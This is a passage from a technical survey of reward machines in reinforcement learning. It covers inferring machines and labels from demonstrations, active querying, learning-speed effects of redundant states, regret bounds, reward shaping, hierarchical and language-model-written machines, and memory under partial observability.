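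Shehab and colleagues simulated this for the block tasks with runs of 20 steps. In the stack task, 24 machines fitted the data from 1,000 demonstrations, and 4 still fitted after 5,000. The four were the true machine, an incorrect one, and a renaming of each. In the incorrect machine, building *a* again at the last stage moves the machine back to the previous stage. Ruling out this machine took more than 100,000 demonstrations, and a million were enough.

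In the stack-avoid task, 40 machines fitted 100 demonstrations, 4 fitted 1,000, and 4 still fitted a million. The incorrect machine stays in the state "a built" when the robot passes through d, so passing through this bad configuration has no consequence in the machine. Unlike the merger of success and failure, this mistake concerns observable behaviour. A robot that returns to a after passing through d acts at random, while one that returns without passing through d still has a goal. An observer would rarely see this difference, because a robot that moves at random rarely rebuilds a within the remaining steps.

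The robot-arm experiment involves continuous motion rather than a small set of configurations. A simulated arm with two joints has to visit three poses, and the expert is a neural network that Shehab and colleagues trained for 20 million time steps. They divided the joint angles and speeds into about 17.4 million environment states and limited the arm to 25 combinations of forces. For a three-state machine, the depth bound would be about 157 million labels, but an episode lasted only 160 steps. Any success in such a setting therefore has to come from the structure of the task, not from the theorem.

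The method was also applied to 200 recorded runs of thirsty mice in a maze with a water port, each 22 steps long. With two states allowed, it found a unique machine. This machine matches the mice's apparent pattern of heading for the water first and then switching to other activities, such as exploring the maze.

Finding rewards for this machine was harder. The mice never visited most of the maze's states, and about 92% of the estimated action probabilities were 0, which is impossible under a soft policy. Shehab and colleagues raised every probability below 0.05 to 0.05 and looked for the rewards whose policy came closest to the estimated one. That policy was at a distance of 2.66 from the estimated one, compared with 2.97 for a policy that chooses actions uniformly at random, so it was only about a tenth closer. A machine with three states did no better, at 2.71. The two states may still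 describe fairly well when the mice change their behaviour, but the rewards explain little of what the mice do in each state.

### When the labels are unknown too

In their 2026 paper, Shehab and colleagues consider an observer who doesn't know the labels. They replace the prefix tree policy with the history policy, which gives the probability of each action after each sequence of environment states.

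The solver now has to choose a label for every environment state as well as the machine's transitions. When the agent enters an environment state, that state's label determines how the machine moves. The lemma still holds, so if the expert acts differently in the same environment state after two histories, the labels along those histories must lead to different machine states. The depth bound is still |S| · u_max², and the proof again removes repeated triples.

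In the patrol task, there are 4¹⁵, or about a billion, ways to assign four labels to 16 cells when the first cell's label is fixed. At depth 9, the solver narrowed these down to 36 solutions, all of which match the true machine and labelling except for the names used. The three machine states other than the start can swap names in six ways, and so can the three labels other than the first cell's, which gives 36 combinations. The method also recovered the rooms when they had irregular shapes, like *Tetris* pieces.

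In another task, the agent repeatedly carries goods from a pickup point to a drop-off point and has to avoid a danger zone. At depth 9, the solver found 12 solutions, again all renamings. It gave separate labels to the pickup point, the drop-off point and the danger zone, and one label to all other cells.

Success depends on the labels changing the machine's state. Suppose the true machine has one state and gives a reward of 1 whenever the agent enters a goal cell. The expert's choices then don't depend on its history, so there are no negative examples, and the solver may give every cell the same label. A one-state machine with one label gives a constant reward, under which a soft agent would move at random instead of heading for the goal. The 2026 paper leaves the search for rewards to earlier methods, so this is the same gap as in the letter-and-parcel example. The problem doesn't arise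 in the patrol task, because each room's label changes the machine's state at some stage.

### Asking only useful questions

The number of histories grows exponentially with depth. In the patrol task, depth 9 produced about 382,000 histories and 414 million negative examples, taking up 24.76 GB of memory. Shehab and colleagues grouped the negative examples by the cell in which their histories end and gave the solver only 5,000 from each group, picked at random.

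Many histories add no information. A longer history can't rule out any more candidates if the extra steps at its end leave the true machine in the same state. The observer doesn't know the true machine, but can look for histories on which the remaining candidates disagree, as the active version of the method does.

1. Solve the problem at a small depth and take a sample of the machines that fit.
2. Search for pairs of histories, one step longer than before, that end in the same cell.
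3. Rank each pair by how evenly it divides the sample into machines that end in one state after both histories and machines that end in two different states.
4. Find out how the expert acts after the histories in the highest-ranked pairs.
5. If its actions differ, add the pair as a negative example and solve again.
6. Increase the depth by one and repeat until all the remaining machines are renamings of one another.

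Suppose about half of the candidate machines assign two histories to the same state. If the expert acts differently after those histories, that half is ruled out. If it acts the same way after both, no candidates are ruled out, because an expert can act the same way in different states.

For the patrol task, the active method started at depth 6 with 1,152 candidates, and the observer could query 250 pairs at each further depth. With a sample of 200 candidates, 96.6% of 30 trials had narrowed the candidates to the 36 correct solutions by depth 13, compared with 83.3% with a sample of 100. When the observer chose pairs at random, an average of 378 candidates remained.

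The table compares the active method with the exhaustive one on this task.

| | Exhaustive | Active |
|---|---|---|
| Final depth | 9 | 13 |
| Histories | 382,000 | 10,300 |
| Negative examples | 414 million | 292,000 |
| Memory for negative examples | 24.76 GB | 0.147 GB |
| Average total time | 7,186 s | 3,545 s |

The active method used less than a hundredth of the memory and took about half as long. Solving the initial problem at depth 6 took 2,350 of its 3,545 seconds. All the later solving took about 67 seconds, and most of the remaining time went to searching for useful pairs. Starting at a shallower depth would make the initial problem easier to solve but leave more candidates to eliminate.

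The warehouse task shows this trade-off. More than 150,000 candidates fitted at the starting depth of 3, and Shehab and colleagues kept 10,000 of them. With a sample of 100 candidates, all 15 trials reached the correct solutions by depth 12. With a sample of 50, this took until depth 18. Pairs chosen at random had not ruled out anything useful by depth 20. The exhaustive method is impractical beyond depth 10.

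These savings are possible only if the observer can examine the expert's behaviour after any history the observer chooses, which a fixed set of recordings doesn't allow.

Shehab and colleagues point out that the stopping rule may be stricter than necessary. The observer stops only when the remaining machines are identical apart from names, but could stop as soon as they are all policy-equivalent. In the stack-avoid task with four states allowed, the observer would never stop under the strict rule, because the true machine and the machine that merges success and failure both fit at every depth. A test for policy equivalence could treat these two as one answer. Shehab and colleagues leave it to future work to add such a test to the active method without losing its savings in time and memory.

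## How equivalent machines differ in learning speed

An agent that can see both the environment state and the machine state has the same optimum under any two policy-equivalent machines. It may still need far more experience or computing time to find that optimum with one machine than with the other.

### What a redundant state costs

Ordinary Q-learning on the product keeps a value for each combination of environment state, machine state and action. The office grid has 108 cells and four actions, so each machine state needs 432 values. The base machine needs 1,296 values, and each redundant state adds another 432.

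After each step, the agent updates a single value, in the table for the machine state it was in, so redundant copies of a state split the agent's experience. In the four-state coffee machine, u1a and u1b both mean "coffee in hand", and the label n switches between them. In the corridor with the hall in the middle, an agent that fetches coffee and returns to the hall is in u1b, where it can go right and learn that this earns 1. If it makes a second trip to the station on a later run, it returns to the hall in u1a. The table for u1a still holds its initial values, so the agent has to learn the same thing again.

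Q-learning for reward machines (QRM) avoids this. After a step from s to s′ with label ℓ, the algorithm can work out what reward every machine state u would have given and which state u′ would have followed. It therefore updates all the tables at once, moving each Qᵘ(s, a) towards

ρ(u, ℓ) + γ · max Qᵘ′(s′, a′).

An agent that walks into the office without coffee also learns how to reach the office with coffee. Toro Icarte and colleagues later generalised the idea as CRM (counterfactual experiences for reward machines), which passes these hypothetical steps to any algorithm that can learn from them. CRM and QRM are identical when values are stored in a table.

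Under QRM, redundant states require no extra experience if the Q-tables of equivalent machine states start out equal and the algorithm computes all the updates for a step from the old values. For any label, equivalent states give the same reward and lead to states that are again equivalent, so their tables receive the same update and stay equal. With the same tie-breaking, the agent then acts exactly as it would with the minimal machine.

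The redundant states still take computing time, because QRM and CRM make one update per machine state at every step. Toro Icarte and colleagues report running times that show how quickly this extra computation accumulates.

| Environment | Q-learning on the product | CRM |
|---|---|---|
| Office grid, one task | 2.5 s | 11.9 s |
| Office grid, four tasks | 2.9 s | 32.1 s |
| Minecraft-style grid, one task | 0.9 min | 6.3 min |
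| Minecraft-style grid, ten tasks | 1.3 min | 49.2 min |

Training on several tasks is slower because CRM updates the machine states of every task, not just the current one. Running the updates in parallel reduces the slowdown.

With neural networks instead of tables, the Q-values of equivalent machine states no longer stay equal. QRM trains a separate network for each machine state, each starting from different random weights. CRM trains one network that takes the machine state as an input, but the network has to learn that the two states are equivalent.

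The agent can also learn policies for subgoals rather than for machine states. *Induction and Exploitation of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning* (Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues, 2020) uses automata whose transitions carry subgoal conditions such as "at the office". One of its methods trains a policy for each condition, and all machine states with that condition on an outgoing transition share the policy. A redundant state then adds only a small table for choosing which condition to pursue.

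### When extra states help

Extra states can also speed up learning. Toro Icarte and colleagues test a hierarchical method, HRM, that learns one policy for each transition between machine states and a higher-level policy that chooses among them. In one task, a simulated running robot receives a reward of 1,000 for reaching point F. The reward machine has six states and advances when the robot reaches B, C, D, E and F. Since the robot passes the earlier points on its way to F, a two-state machine that advances only at F would give the same rewards on every trace the robot can produce.

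The additional states gave HRM a series of nearby goals, and it learned to reach F in fewer than 90 steps. CRM used the same six-state machine but gained little from it, because the hypothetical steps rarely contained a reward. CRM reached F in 120 steps in some runs but was unreliable overall.

A drawback of HRM is that it trains each policy to reach the next machine state as fast as possible, regardless of what comes afterwards. In the office grid, the agent therefore goes to the nearest coffee station even when a more distant one would make the whole trip shorter. In a task where a robot has to run back and forth between two points, HRM completed about six laps per episode and CRM about nine, because the HRM robot ran past each turning point at full speed. With a method like this, the choice between equivalent machines can affect which policy the agent learns as well as how quickly it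 learns.

### Regret and the number of machine states

In *Exploration in Reward Machines with Low Regret*, Bourel, Jonsson and colleagues (2023) measure learning performance by regret, the difference between an optimal agent's expected reward over T steps and the reward the learner collects. Their learner knows the reward machine but not the environment's transition probabilities, and it maximises average reward per step rather than discounted return.

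Let n be the number of environment states, k the number of actions and m the number of machine states. The diameter D is the expected number of steps the agent needs, with the best policy, to travel between the two product states that are hardest to connect. UCRL2, a standard algorithm that knows nothing about reward machines, has a regret on the product of at most about

D · √(k · nm · T · (nm + log T)),

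up to constant factors. It has to estimate the transition probabilities separately for all nm product states. But the environment moves in the same way whatever state the machine is in. Bourel and colleagues' algorithm, UCRL-RM, therefore pools the data and estimates only the probabilities for the n environment states. The regret of one version is at most about

√(c · k · T · (n + log T)) + D · √(T · log T).

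The constant c is the sum of squared distances, one for each environment state. Each distance is like the diameter D, but covers only trips between machine states that can follow the current one within one step. None of these distances exceeds D, so c is at most nD².

The bound for UCRL-RM is thus smaller by a factor of about m while T is moderate, and by about √m once log T dominates. Bourel and colleagues also give an example in which the machine states form a ring and the agent can move either way around it. As the ring grows, the restricted distances stay the same while D grows in proportion to m. Here the improvement can reach a factor of m² for moderate T and m^1.5 for large T.

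Although m no longer appears in the new bound, D can still depend on it. Suppose the agent patrols four rooms in order, and a designer writes out two laps before the machine returns to its start. The machine now has eight states instead of four and gives the same rewards. Going from one machine state to the previous one takes nearly two laps instead of one, so D roughly doubles. The UCRL-RM bound doubles too, and the UCRL2 bound becomes about four times as large when T is moderate.

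For UCRL-RM, this increase affects only the bound. The algorithm's estimates don't involve the machine state, and its planning step gives equivalent machine states equal values. With the same tie-breaking, it takes the same actions under both machines, so the smaller bound applies to both. UCRL2 does need more data, because it estimates the probabilities for each copy separately.

Bourel and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, every algorithm has an expected regret of at least a constant times √(D · n · k · T). This bound does not contain the number of machine states, m, either, but D is at least 6m in the environments they use for the proof. They leave open whether a better lower bound would contain m explicitly.

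In the experiments, the agent patrolled the two ends of a six-state river, three corners of a two-room grid or four corners of a four-room grid. UCRL-RM's regret, averaged over 100 to 200 runs, was much lower than that of three general-purpose algorithms that worked on the product, even though all of them knew the rewards.

### Shaped rewards in practice

Toro Icarte and colleagues tested whether potential shaping, with their automatically computed potentials, speeds up learning. In 60 trials on the office grid, shaping improved Q-learning and CRM but made HRM worse. They were not certain why. In six trials on each of ten maps of the Minecraft-style grid, shaping again helped Q-learning and CRM but not HRM.

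Shaping did not help in the two continuous environments, the running robot and water world. In water world, the agent has to touch coloured balls moving in a box in a given order. When the agent learned ten of these tasks together, shaping made every method worse.

Part of the explanation may be that, with tables, shaping only changes the initial values. Compare an agent with shaped rewards to one with the original rewards whose initial values are higher by Φ(u). When both experience the same step, the shaped agent moves its value towards

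r + γΦ(u′) − Φ(u) + γ · (max Qᵘ′(s′, a′) − Φ(u′)) = r + γ · max Qᵘ′(s′, a′) − Φ(u),

where Q stands for the other agent's values. This is exactly Φ(u) less than the other agent's target, so the difference between the tables never changes. Since Φ(u) is the same for all actions, both agents always prefer the same ones.

Toro Icarte and colleagues set all initial values to 2, so that the agent would try every action until its value fell. In their coffee task, the potentials are −0.9 without coffee and −1 with it, so shaping has the same effect as starting the values at 1.1 and 1. The best possible values in any building are 0.9 and 1, so the shaped agent has much less overestimation to correct. A neural network has no table of initial values to shift, so there is less reason to expect the same benefit in water world.

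The choice of potential matters too. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues set the potential to the number of automaton states minus the distance to the accepting state. They compared two distances, the shortest path and the longest path without a loop. Their coffee automaton has four states, with a shortcut from the start to the accepting state for grids where the coffee and the office share a cell. With γ = 0.99, picking up coffee adds −0.03 to the reward under the shortest-path distance, because the shortcut makes the start state as close to the accepting state as the state reached by picking up coffee. Under the longest-path distance, it adds 0.97.

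Across 20 runs on sets of 50 random office grids, both versions learned faster than QRM without shaping. The longest-path version was faster than the other in every task with more than one route to success. However, these potentials are not 0 at the end of an episode, so they can change the optimal policy. The failure state has a potential of about minus a million, so if the agent sometimes moved in an unintended direction, it might learn to avoid going anywhere near a decoration.

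### Hierarchies and their flat equivalents

Some machines are easier to learn when the designer splits them into parts. *Hierarchies of Reward Machines* (Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues, 2022) lets one machine call another, as a program calls a subroutine. When the called machine reaches its accepting state, control returns to the caller. No machine may call itself, directly or indirectly, so each has a height, the largest number of nested calls it can make.

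"Hierarchies of Reward Machines" proves that every hierarchy has an equivalent flat machine, which accepts and rejects exactly the same traces. In the paper's tasks, the only reward is 1 for success, so the rewards agree as well. But the paper also proves that the number of states and transitions in the flat machine can grow exponentially with the height of the hierarchy.

For example, let M₁ finish after one office visit, and let each later machine call the previous one twice in a row. M₁ needs two states and every other machine three, so ten levels need 29 states in total. The top machine finishes after 2⁹ = 512 visits. A flat machine needs 513 states for this, one for each count from 0 to 512. The hierarchy distinguishes the same counts by keeping a list of unfinished calls.

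Furelos-Blanco and colleagues tested learning on a Minecraft-style grid and in water world, with five runs and a limit of two hours for learning the machines. In a task that involves making a bucket and then using it, their method learned the hierarchy in 1.5 seconds by reusing the bucket machine. Flat machines for the same task took longer:

| Method | Time |
|---|---|
| Furelos-Blanco and colleagues' method, hierarchical | 1.5 s |
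| The same method, flat | 3.2 s |
| JIRP | 17.1 s |
| DeepSynth | 325.6 s |
| LRM | 347.5 s |

JIRP and the flat version of the hierarchical method found the same four-state machine. DeepSynth and LRM look for machines that predict the next label, and DeepSynth's averaged 13.4 states. For harder tasks, such as making a book from paper and leather, the hierarchical method needed at most a few minutes, while learning a useful flat machine was infeasible.

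Some of the difficulty came from how the methods represent transitions. In water world, the agent can touch balls of several of the six colours at once, which gives 2⁶ = 64 possible labels. For the task "red, then green", two transitions are enough if each has a condition such as "the label includes red". JIRP, DeepSynth and LRM instead list every label separately, and since half of the labels include any given colour, they need 32 transitions for each of the two steps, or 64 in total.

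Giving the learner more machines to call can slow learning. In the Minecraft-style grid, it learned five to seven times faster when it could call only the machines a task needed.

Furelos-Blanco and colleagues also compared how fast agents learn policies when given hierarchical or flat machines, using minimal flat machines to make the comparison fair. The hierarchy made little difference in the bucket task but sped up learning in two longer tasks. It helped little when rewards were frequent or when the agent couldn't fail permanently. As with HRM, the agent optimises each part separately, so the complete policy may not be optimal.

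### Searching without the renamings

When an algorithm searches for a machine that fits some data, it can also waste time on machines that differ only in the names of their states. A machine with n reachable states and a fixed start state has (n − 1)! such versions, or 362,880 for ten states. The problem is worst when no machine of the current size fits, because the algorithm must rule out every version of every candidate before it can try a larger size.

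Symmetry-breaking constraints allow only one version of each machine. In the 2020 work, Furelos-Blanco and colleagues number the states in the order a breadth-first search finds them. The search starts at state 1, follows its outgoing transitions in a fixed order of labels, and gives each new state the next free number. It then does the same from state 2, and so on. Because the order is fixed, each machine has only one valid numbering.

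Suppose the labels in the base coffee machine are ordered c, o, d, n. From the start, c leads to "coffee in hand", which becomes state 2. From there, o leads to "done", which becomes state 3. The solver can reject any version with these two numbers swapped, without checking it against the data.

Furelos-Blanco and colleagues report that the constraints speed up automaton learning. In two of their office tasks, delivering both coffee and mail and visiting four locations in order, the smallest automaton has six states. The start, success and failure states have fixed names, so only the other three can be renamed, which gives 3! = 6 versions of the same automaton. When the learner allows more than one transition between two states, it also numbers the transitions. Swapping the numbers creates further duplicates, which the constraints also remove.

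The constraints remove only duplicates and keep at least one copy of each machine, so they don't affect which behaviours the learner can find. They don't remove machines that are equivalent for other reasons, such as potential shaping.

### Reward machines written by language models

A designer can ask a language model to write a reward machine instead of searching for one that fits data. In *ARM-FM*, Creus Castanyer, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) give a language model a description and a picture of the task. The language model writes the reward machine, the code that detects its labels, and a short description of each machine state. A second model criticises the result and the first revises it, over several rounds. The agent's policy receives a numerical encoding of the state descriptions, so it can apply what it learns in one state to others with similar meanings.

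They had a language model judge whether the machines and the code were correct for 1,000 randomly generated grid tasks. Larger models wrote correct ones more often, and some were better at writing machines than code. They also trained agents on other tasks. In three difficult grid tasks with keys and locked doors, only the agent with the generated reward machine succeeded. In a Minecraft-like world, an agent with a generated machine learned to collect wood, stone, iron and finally a diamond, while the same algorithm without the machine made little progress. These results are averages over three runs.

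Neither evaluation tests equivalence to a reference machine. A judge may miss a wrong transition, and an agent can succeed with a faulty machine if the agent never produces the traces on which the fault matters. An agent can also fail with a machine that encodes the task correctly but gives too little guidance.

People corrected both kinds of problem in some of the machines that OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o wrote for these other tasks. In one grid task, the machine had no transition for dropping a key after picking it up, so it could still record the agent as holding a key it had dropped. In another, the machine gave rewards too rarely, and a person suggested adding some for entering new rooms. In robot-arm tasks, the agent learned to grasp an object but not to move it to its destination until a person changed the size of the rewards.

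Creus Castanyer and colleagues also argue that the added rewards preserve the optimal policy if no loop in the machine has a positive total reward and the final reward is larger than anything the agent can collect without finishing. These conditions are not sufficient with discounting. For example, if delivery earns 1, the one-off bonus of 0.45 for picking up coffee meets both conditions, but the bonus can still make an agent choose nearby coffee that it can never deliver.

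Related methods use language models differently. According to Creus Castanyer and colleagues, L*LM (2025) uses a language model to answer the queries of Angluin's L* algorithm, but it also needs expert demonstrations and trains no agents. Alsadat and colleagues (2025) use a language model's text as feedback for a solver that infers the machine. Creus Castanyer and colleagues suggest that formal verification could eventually correct generated machines automatically. If a trusted machine for the same task exists, running it in parallel with the generated machine would already detect any difference in their rewards and produce a trace that shows it.

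## When redundant states supply memory the agent needs

In the comparisons so far, the agent could see the full environment state. Many agents see only part of it, such as the room they are in. If such an agent chooses actions using only its current observation and the machine state, the machine state is its only memory. Two machines that give the same rewards on every trace can then allow very different behaviour.

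### The light and the doors

An agent enters a lobby, where a light is red or green with equal probability. It then walks into a hall, where it can't see the light, and opens one of two doors. The prize is behind the left door if the light was red and the right door if it was green. Opening either door ends the episode.

The labels are r and g for the colour of the light, h for entering the hall, w for opening the door with the prize, and n for opening the other door. The reward is 1 for w and 0 for everything else, so a one-state machine gives every reward correctly. The following machine also stores the colour of the light.

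| Machine state | r | g | h | w | n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| m0, light not seen | mr, 0 | mg, 0 | m0, 0 | m0, **1** | m0, 0 |
| mr, light was red | mr, 0 | mr, 0 | mr, 0 | mr, **1** | mr, 0 |
| mg, light was green | mg, 0 | mg, 0 | mg, 0 | mg, **1** | mg, 0 |

The agent opens a door at the third step, so the right choice is worth 0.9² = 0.81. With the light-storing machine, the agent can go left in (hall, mr) and right in (hall, mg), for an expected return of 0.81. With the one-state machine, the hall looks the same after either colour. If the agent goes left with probability q, its expected return is

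0.81 · (½q + ½(1 − q)) = 0.405,

whatever q is. Minimising by rewards turns the first machine into the second, because all three states give the same reward for each label and so never leave their starting block. This halves the best return the agent can achieve.

The result is consistent with the theorem that equivalent machine states have equal Q-values, because the theorem compares values in the same environment state, which here includes the location of the prize. If the prize is on the left, opening the left door is worth 1 in both mr and mg. But the agent doesn't see where the prize is, and in the hall the machine state is its only evidence. Given that evidence, going left is worth 1 in mr and 0 in mg.

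### Perfect reward machines

Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Reward Machines*, develop an answer that they first published in 2019. Their running example has three rooms connected by a hallway. Pressing a button in one room makes a cookie appear at random in the green or the blue room, and eating it earns 1. The agent sees only the room it is in. They compare three machines that give the same rewards:

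- The one-state machine rewards eating the cookie and stores nothing.
- The three-state machine distinguishes "no cookie", "cookie somewhere" and "cookie in the green room". This is enough for an optimal policy, which presses the button, checks the blue room and, if it is empty, goes to the green room.
- The four-state machine also has a state for "cookie in the blue room", so it can predict what the agent will find even if the agent checks the green room first.

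Toro Icarte and colleagues call the four-state machine perfect. Let H be the history of observations and actions so far, o the current observation and x the current machine state. The agent takes an action a, then receives a reward r and sees a new observation o′. A reward machine is perfect for an environment if, for every history that any policy can produce,

Pr(o′, r | H, a) = Pr(o′, r | o, x, a).

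With a perfect machine, once the agent knows the current observation and the machine state, the rest of the history doesn't help predict the next observation or reward. The pairs (o, x) then form an ordinary MDP, and Toro Icarte and colleagues prove that an optimal policy for this MDP is also optimal among all policies that use the whole history. The light-storing machine is perfect, but the one-state machine isn't, because it doesn't store the colour of the light, which helps predict what is behind the left door.

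A perfect machine exists if the agent can reach only finitely many belief states. A belief state gives the probability of each environment state, given everything the agent has observed. This condition can fail in very simple environments. Suppose the light flickers and shows the correct colour only 80% of the time, independently at each step, and the agent can stay in the lobby to look again. After k looks that all show red, the probability that the prize is on the left is 4ᵏ/(4ᵏ + 1), which is 80%, 94% and 98.5% after one, two and three looks. Each further look changes the prediction, so no finite machine is perfect.

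The agent may not need a perfect machine, though. With γ = 0.9, going to a door after one look succeeds with probability 0.8. Waiting for a second look is worth only about 0.78 on the same scale, because discounting from the delay outweighs the benefit of the extra information. An optimal agent therefore goes to a door after one look, so the light-storing machine is enough.

### Learning by prediction

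Since the smallest machine that fits the rewards may store nothing useful, Toro Icarte and colleagues look for the machine that best predicts what comes next. Predicting observations can be expensive, particularly if they are images, so their method predicts labels instead. For each machine state u and current label σ, let N(u, σ) be the set of labels that ever come next in the recorded traces. The method looks for a machine with at most a given number of states that minimises

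Σ log |N(u, σ)|,

summed over all steps of all traces, where u and σ are the machine state and label at each step. A machine scores well if few labels can follow in each situation. The rewards play no part in the search. The method fills them in afterwards by averaging the observed rewards for each machine state and label.

With unlimited data from a policy that tries every action, every perfect machine within the size limit minimises this sum, but a machine that minimises it may not be perfect. In the example with the light and the doors, the next label in the hall can be w or n, depending on which door the agent opens. This is true for the one-state machine and also in states mr and mg of the machine that stores the light. The two machines therefore have the same score, so minimising the sum does not favour storing the light.

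The problem is solved if the labels also record which door the agent opened. With the one-state machine, four labels can then follow h: left or right, each with or without the prize. In mr, only "left, prize" and "right, empty" can follow. The last step of each trace contributes log 4 with the one-state machine and log 2 with the light-storing one, so the search now ranks the light-storing machine higher, even though the rewards are unchanged.

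Toro Icarte and colleagues describe another failure, in which a hidden force usually pulls the agent down when it tries to move up, and a button switches the force off. A perfect machine would record whether the force is on. But the button changes only how likely the labels are, not which ones are possible, so recording the force doesn't improve a machine's score on the objective.

They tested the method in three environments, each with three rooms and a hallway, where actions fail 5% of the time:

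- In the cookie task, the agent has 5,000 steps to eat as many cookies as possible.
- In the symbol task, a sign in one room tells the agent which symbol to visit in another. The right symbol earns 1 and a wrong one −1.
- In the two-key task, the agent has to open two doors to reach coffee. Each door needs its own key, the keys are in random places, and the agent can carry only one at a time.

The agent first acts at random for 200,000 steps, then searches for a machine with up to ten states and learns a policy with it. If the agent observes a label that the machine's sets rule out, it adds the trace to its data and searches again. If this search finds a better machine, the agent relearns its policy from scratch. Each search starts from a random machine, repeatedly makes the best change to a single transition, and restarts when no change helps. On large data sets, this procedure found better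 machines than two exact solvers did within ten minutes.

The method reached an optimal policy in the cookie task and came close in the symbol task. The comparison methods, three with recurrent neural networks as memory and one given the last ten observations, did better than random but made little progress in any task. The comparison favoured them, since it used their best runs but the new method's median over 30 runs.

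One version of the method uses QRM, which updates every machine state's table after each step. These updates make redundant states harmless when the agent sees everything, but here they would make the states useless. When the agent finds the prize behind the left door in mr, QRM also updates the table for mg as if the left door earned 1 there. Each door's value averages out to about 0.5 in both tables, so the agent does no better than with one state.

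Toro Icarte and colleagues therefore update the table for a machine state only if the new label is in that state's set N(u, σ). If the labels record which door the agent opened, "left, prize" is not in the set for mg, so they skip the update. If the only label is w, the mistake remains. They acknowledge that the rule only partly fixes the bias. In the experiments, the QRM version learned faster and found considerably better policies in the two-key task, but it was less stable when the machine came from a weaker search procedure.

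### When the rewards themselves require memory

Whether reward minimisation removes the states that store the light depends on what the labels record. If they record only which door the agent opened, and not whether the prize was there, the machine must give 1 for the left door after r and 0 after g. It has to store the light to give the right rewards, so minimisation keeps those states.

Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026), in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, use this difference to classify rewards. They consider all machines that give every policy the correct expected return, even if individual rewards differ. A reward is structurally dense if at least one such machine exists and all of them are perfect. Otherwise, it is structurally sparse.

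Their dense-reward example resembles the one with the light and the doors. The agent can look at a cue that shows which of two objects to pick, or go straight to a junction and guess. After the pick, it sees the same thing whether or not it was right. With γ = 0.9, looking first is worth 0.81 and guessing is worth 0.45.

Every machine with the correct returns must store the cue. This follows from comparing two policies that differ only after one particular history at the junction, where one picks A and the other B. The expected reward for picking A is 1 higher than for picking B if the agent saw cue A, 1 lower if it saw cue B, and the same if it didn't look. No later label reveals whether the pick was right, so the machine's rewards for the two picks depend only on its state at the junction. It can match all three differences only if it is in a different state in each case.

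In one sparse-reward task, the agent has to reach a visible goal along an invisible path, and returns to the start whenever it steps off. A one-state machine that gives 1 at the goal is always correct, so the reward doesn't require storing any part of the path. Malegaonkar and colleagues prove this for a version with a single choice between left and right, one of which is a trap. The one-state machine isn't perfect there, because an agent that has already fallen into a trap on the left can predict that going left again will fail.

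In that small version, the agent still doesn't need the machine to store anything. If the agent can see that it has just fallen, it can always try left first and go right after a fall. On a longer path, it has to remember which steps were safe.

Malegaonkar and colleagues tested how rewards affect learning on such a path. Their agents used neural networks instead of reward machines as memory, so the results apply to reward machines only by analogy. With a reward only at the goal, five kinds of network with memory succeeded in 14–20% of episodes. Adding a reward of 0.1 for each step of progress along the path raised this to 26–75%, but a network without memory stayed at about 5%. An equally frequent reward for returning to known squares lowered success to 2–7%. Each of those rewards was 1/128 the size of a progress reward, so the two differ in size as well as in what earns them.

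Rewarding progress helped, and so did a bonus for visiting new places. With the original reward, the bonus raised the two best networks to 56% and 63%, although it did not depend on what the networks stored.

### When the labels are noisy

Toro Icarte and colleagues left open how to handle label errors. Even a good sensor can be unreliable about rare events. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* gives the example of a coffee sensor that is right 99% of the time, in an office grid where 2 of the 108 cells have coffee. When the sensor reports coffee, there is only about a 65% chance that coffee is there.

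An agent that treats each report as correct can therefore end up in the wrong machine state. *RM-VLM* (2026), which gets its labels from a vision-language model, notes that this can make the policy significantly worse. In both works, the agent instead keeps a belief, which assigns a probability to each machine state, and updates it at every step according to how likely each label is. *RM-VLM* also accounts for which events can occur together, so evidence about one event can correct an error about another.

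A belief also solves the problem of the flickering light. An agent with the states mr and mg can store the probability of mr as a single number, whereas no finite machine can store every possible degree of confidence. This works only if the machine still has both states, because after minimisation by rewards the belief is always 100% on the single remaining state.

*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* learns a machine from noisy labels by sampling several plausible label sequences from each recorded run. It assumes that the agent knows for certain whether each run succeeded, failed or was unfinished. A logic-based solver then searches for a simple machine that explains most of the sequences, with smaller penalties for leaving uncertain ones unexplained. The resulting agents performed about as well as agents with handwritten machines and better than agents with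 recurrent networks.

That method assumes that the agent can see the environment state. If it couldn't, the preference for simple machines could again remove the memory of the light. Every success contains w, every failure contains n, and an unfinished run contains neither, so a machine that checks only for these two labels fits every run without storing the light.

### Which states are safe to merge

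Under partial observability, two states of a perfect machine are safe to merge if future observations and rewards are the same from both. For every observation and action that can occur in both states, the next observation and reward must have the same probabilities, and the labels that follow must lead to states that are also safe to merge. The merged machine is still perfect, so the agent loses nothing. This is like merging by bisimulation, with observations in place of environment states.

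In the light-storing machine, mr and mg must stay separate because they predict different things behind the left door. But m0 can merge with either, because the agent is in m0 only before it enters the lobby, so m0 shares no observation with the other two. The smallest safe machine therefore has two states. It can start in mr and move to mg if the light is green, and it still allows a return of 0.81.

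The starting machine has to be perfect. Otherwise, the probability of the next observation in a machine state can depend on how the agent got there, and two states may have the same probabilities under one policy but not under another.

*Inferring Reward Machines and Transition Machines from Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Wu, Liu and Zhang, 2025) divides the agent's memory between a reward machine and a transition machine. In its example, the agent needs a key to enter a locked room with a toilet, and earns a reward for sitting on a sofa after visiting the toilet. The smallest reward machine has two states, "toilet visited" and "toilet not visited", and doesn't record whether the agent has the key. The transition machine records this because it has to predict whether the agent will get through the locked door. The agent chooses its actions from its observation and the states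 of both machines.

Like the fast version of JIRP, their algorithm merges states in a tree of recorded traces. Two states can merge only if they give the same output for every observation and action recorded in both. The output is the next observation for the transition machine and the reward for the reward machine. The algorithm also checks any further mergers that each merger forces. With sufficiently complete data, it finds the smallest correct machine of each kind.

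The algorithm learns the transition machine first and adds that machine's state to the observations before learning the reward machine. In a 25 × 25 grid with 10,000 traces, this produced a transition machine with seven states and a reward machine with two. An agent that used both learned an optimal policy. Without the added information, the reward machine needed 15 states. With only 1,000 traces, it needed 218. On a 4 × 4 grid, the algorithm took 3.9 seconds, while two earlier methods each took more than an hour.

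The method works only in deterministic environments, so it doesn't cover a light that is red or green at random.

The safe rule can also keep more states than the agent needs. Suppose a picture in the lobby shows the colour of the carpet behind the doors. The rule keeps a separate state for each colour because the colour predicts a later observation, even though it never affects a reward. The four-state cookie machine likewise has an extra state, since three are enough for an optimal policy. To find such unneeded states, a designer would have to compare the best policies that different machines allow, which Toro Icarte and colleagues consider too computationally demanding for now.
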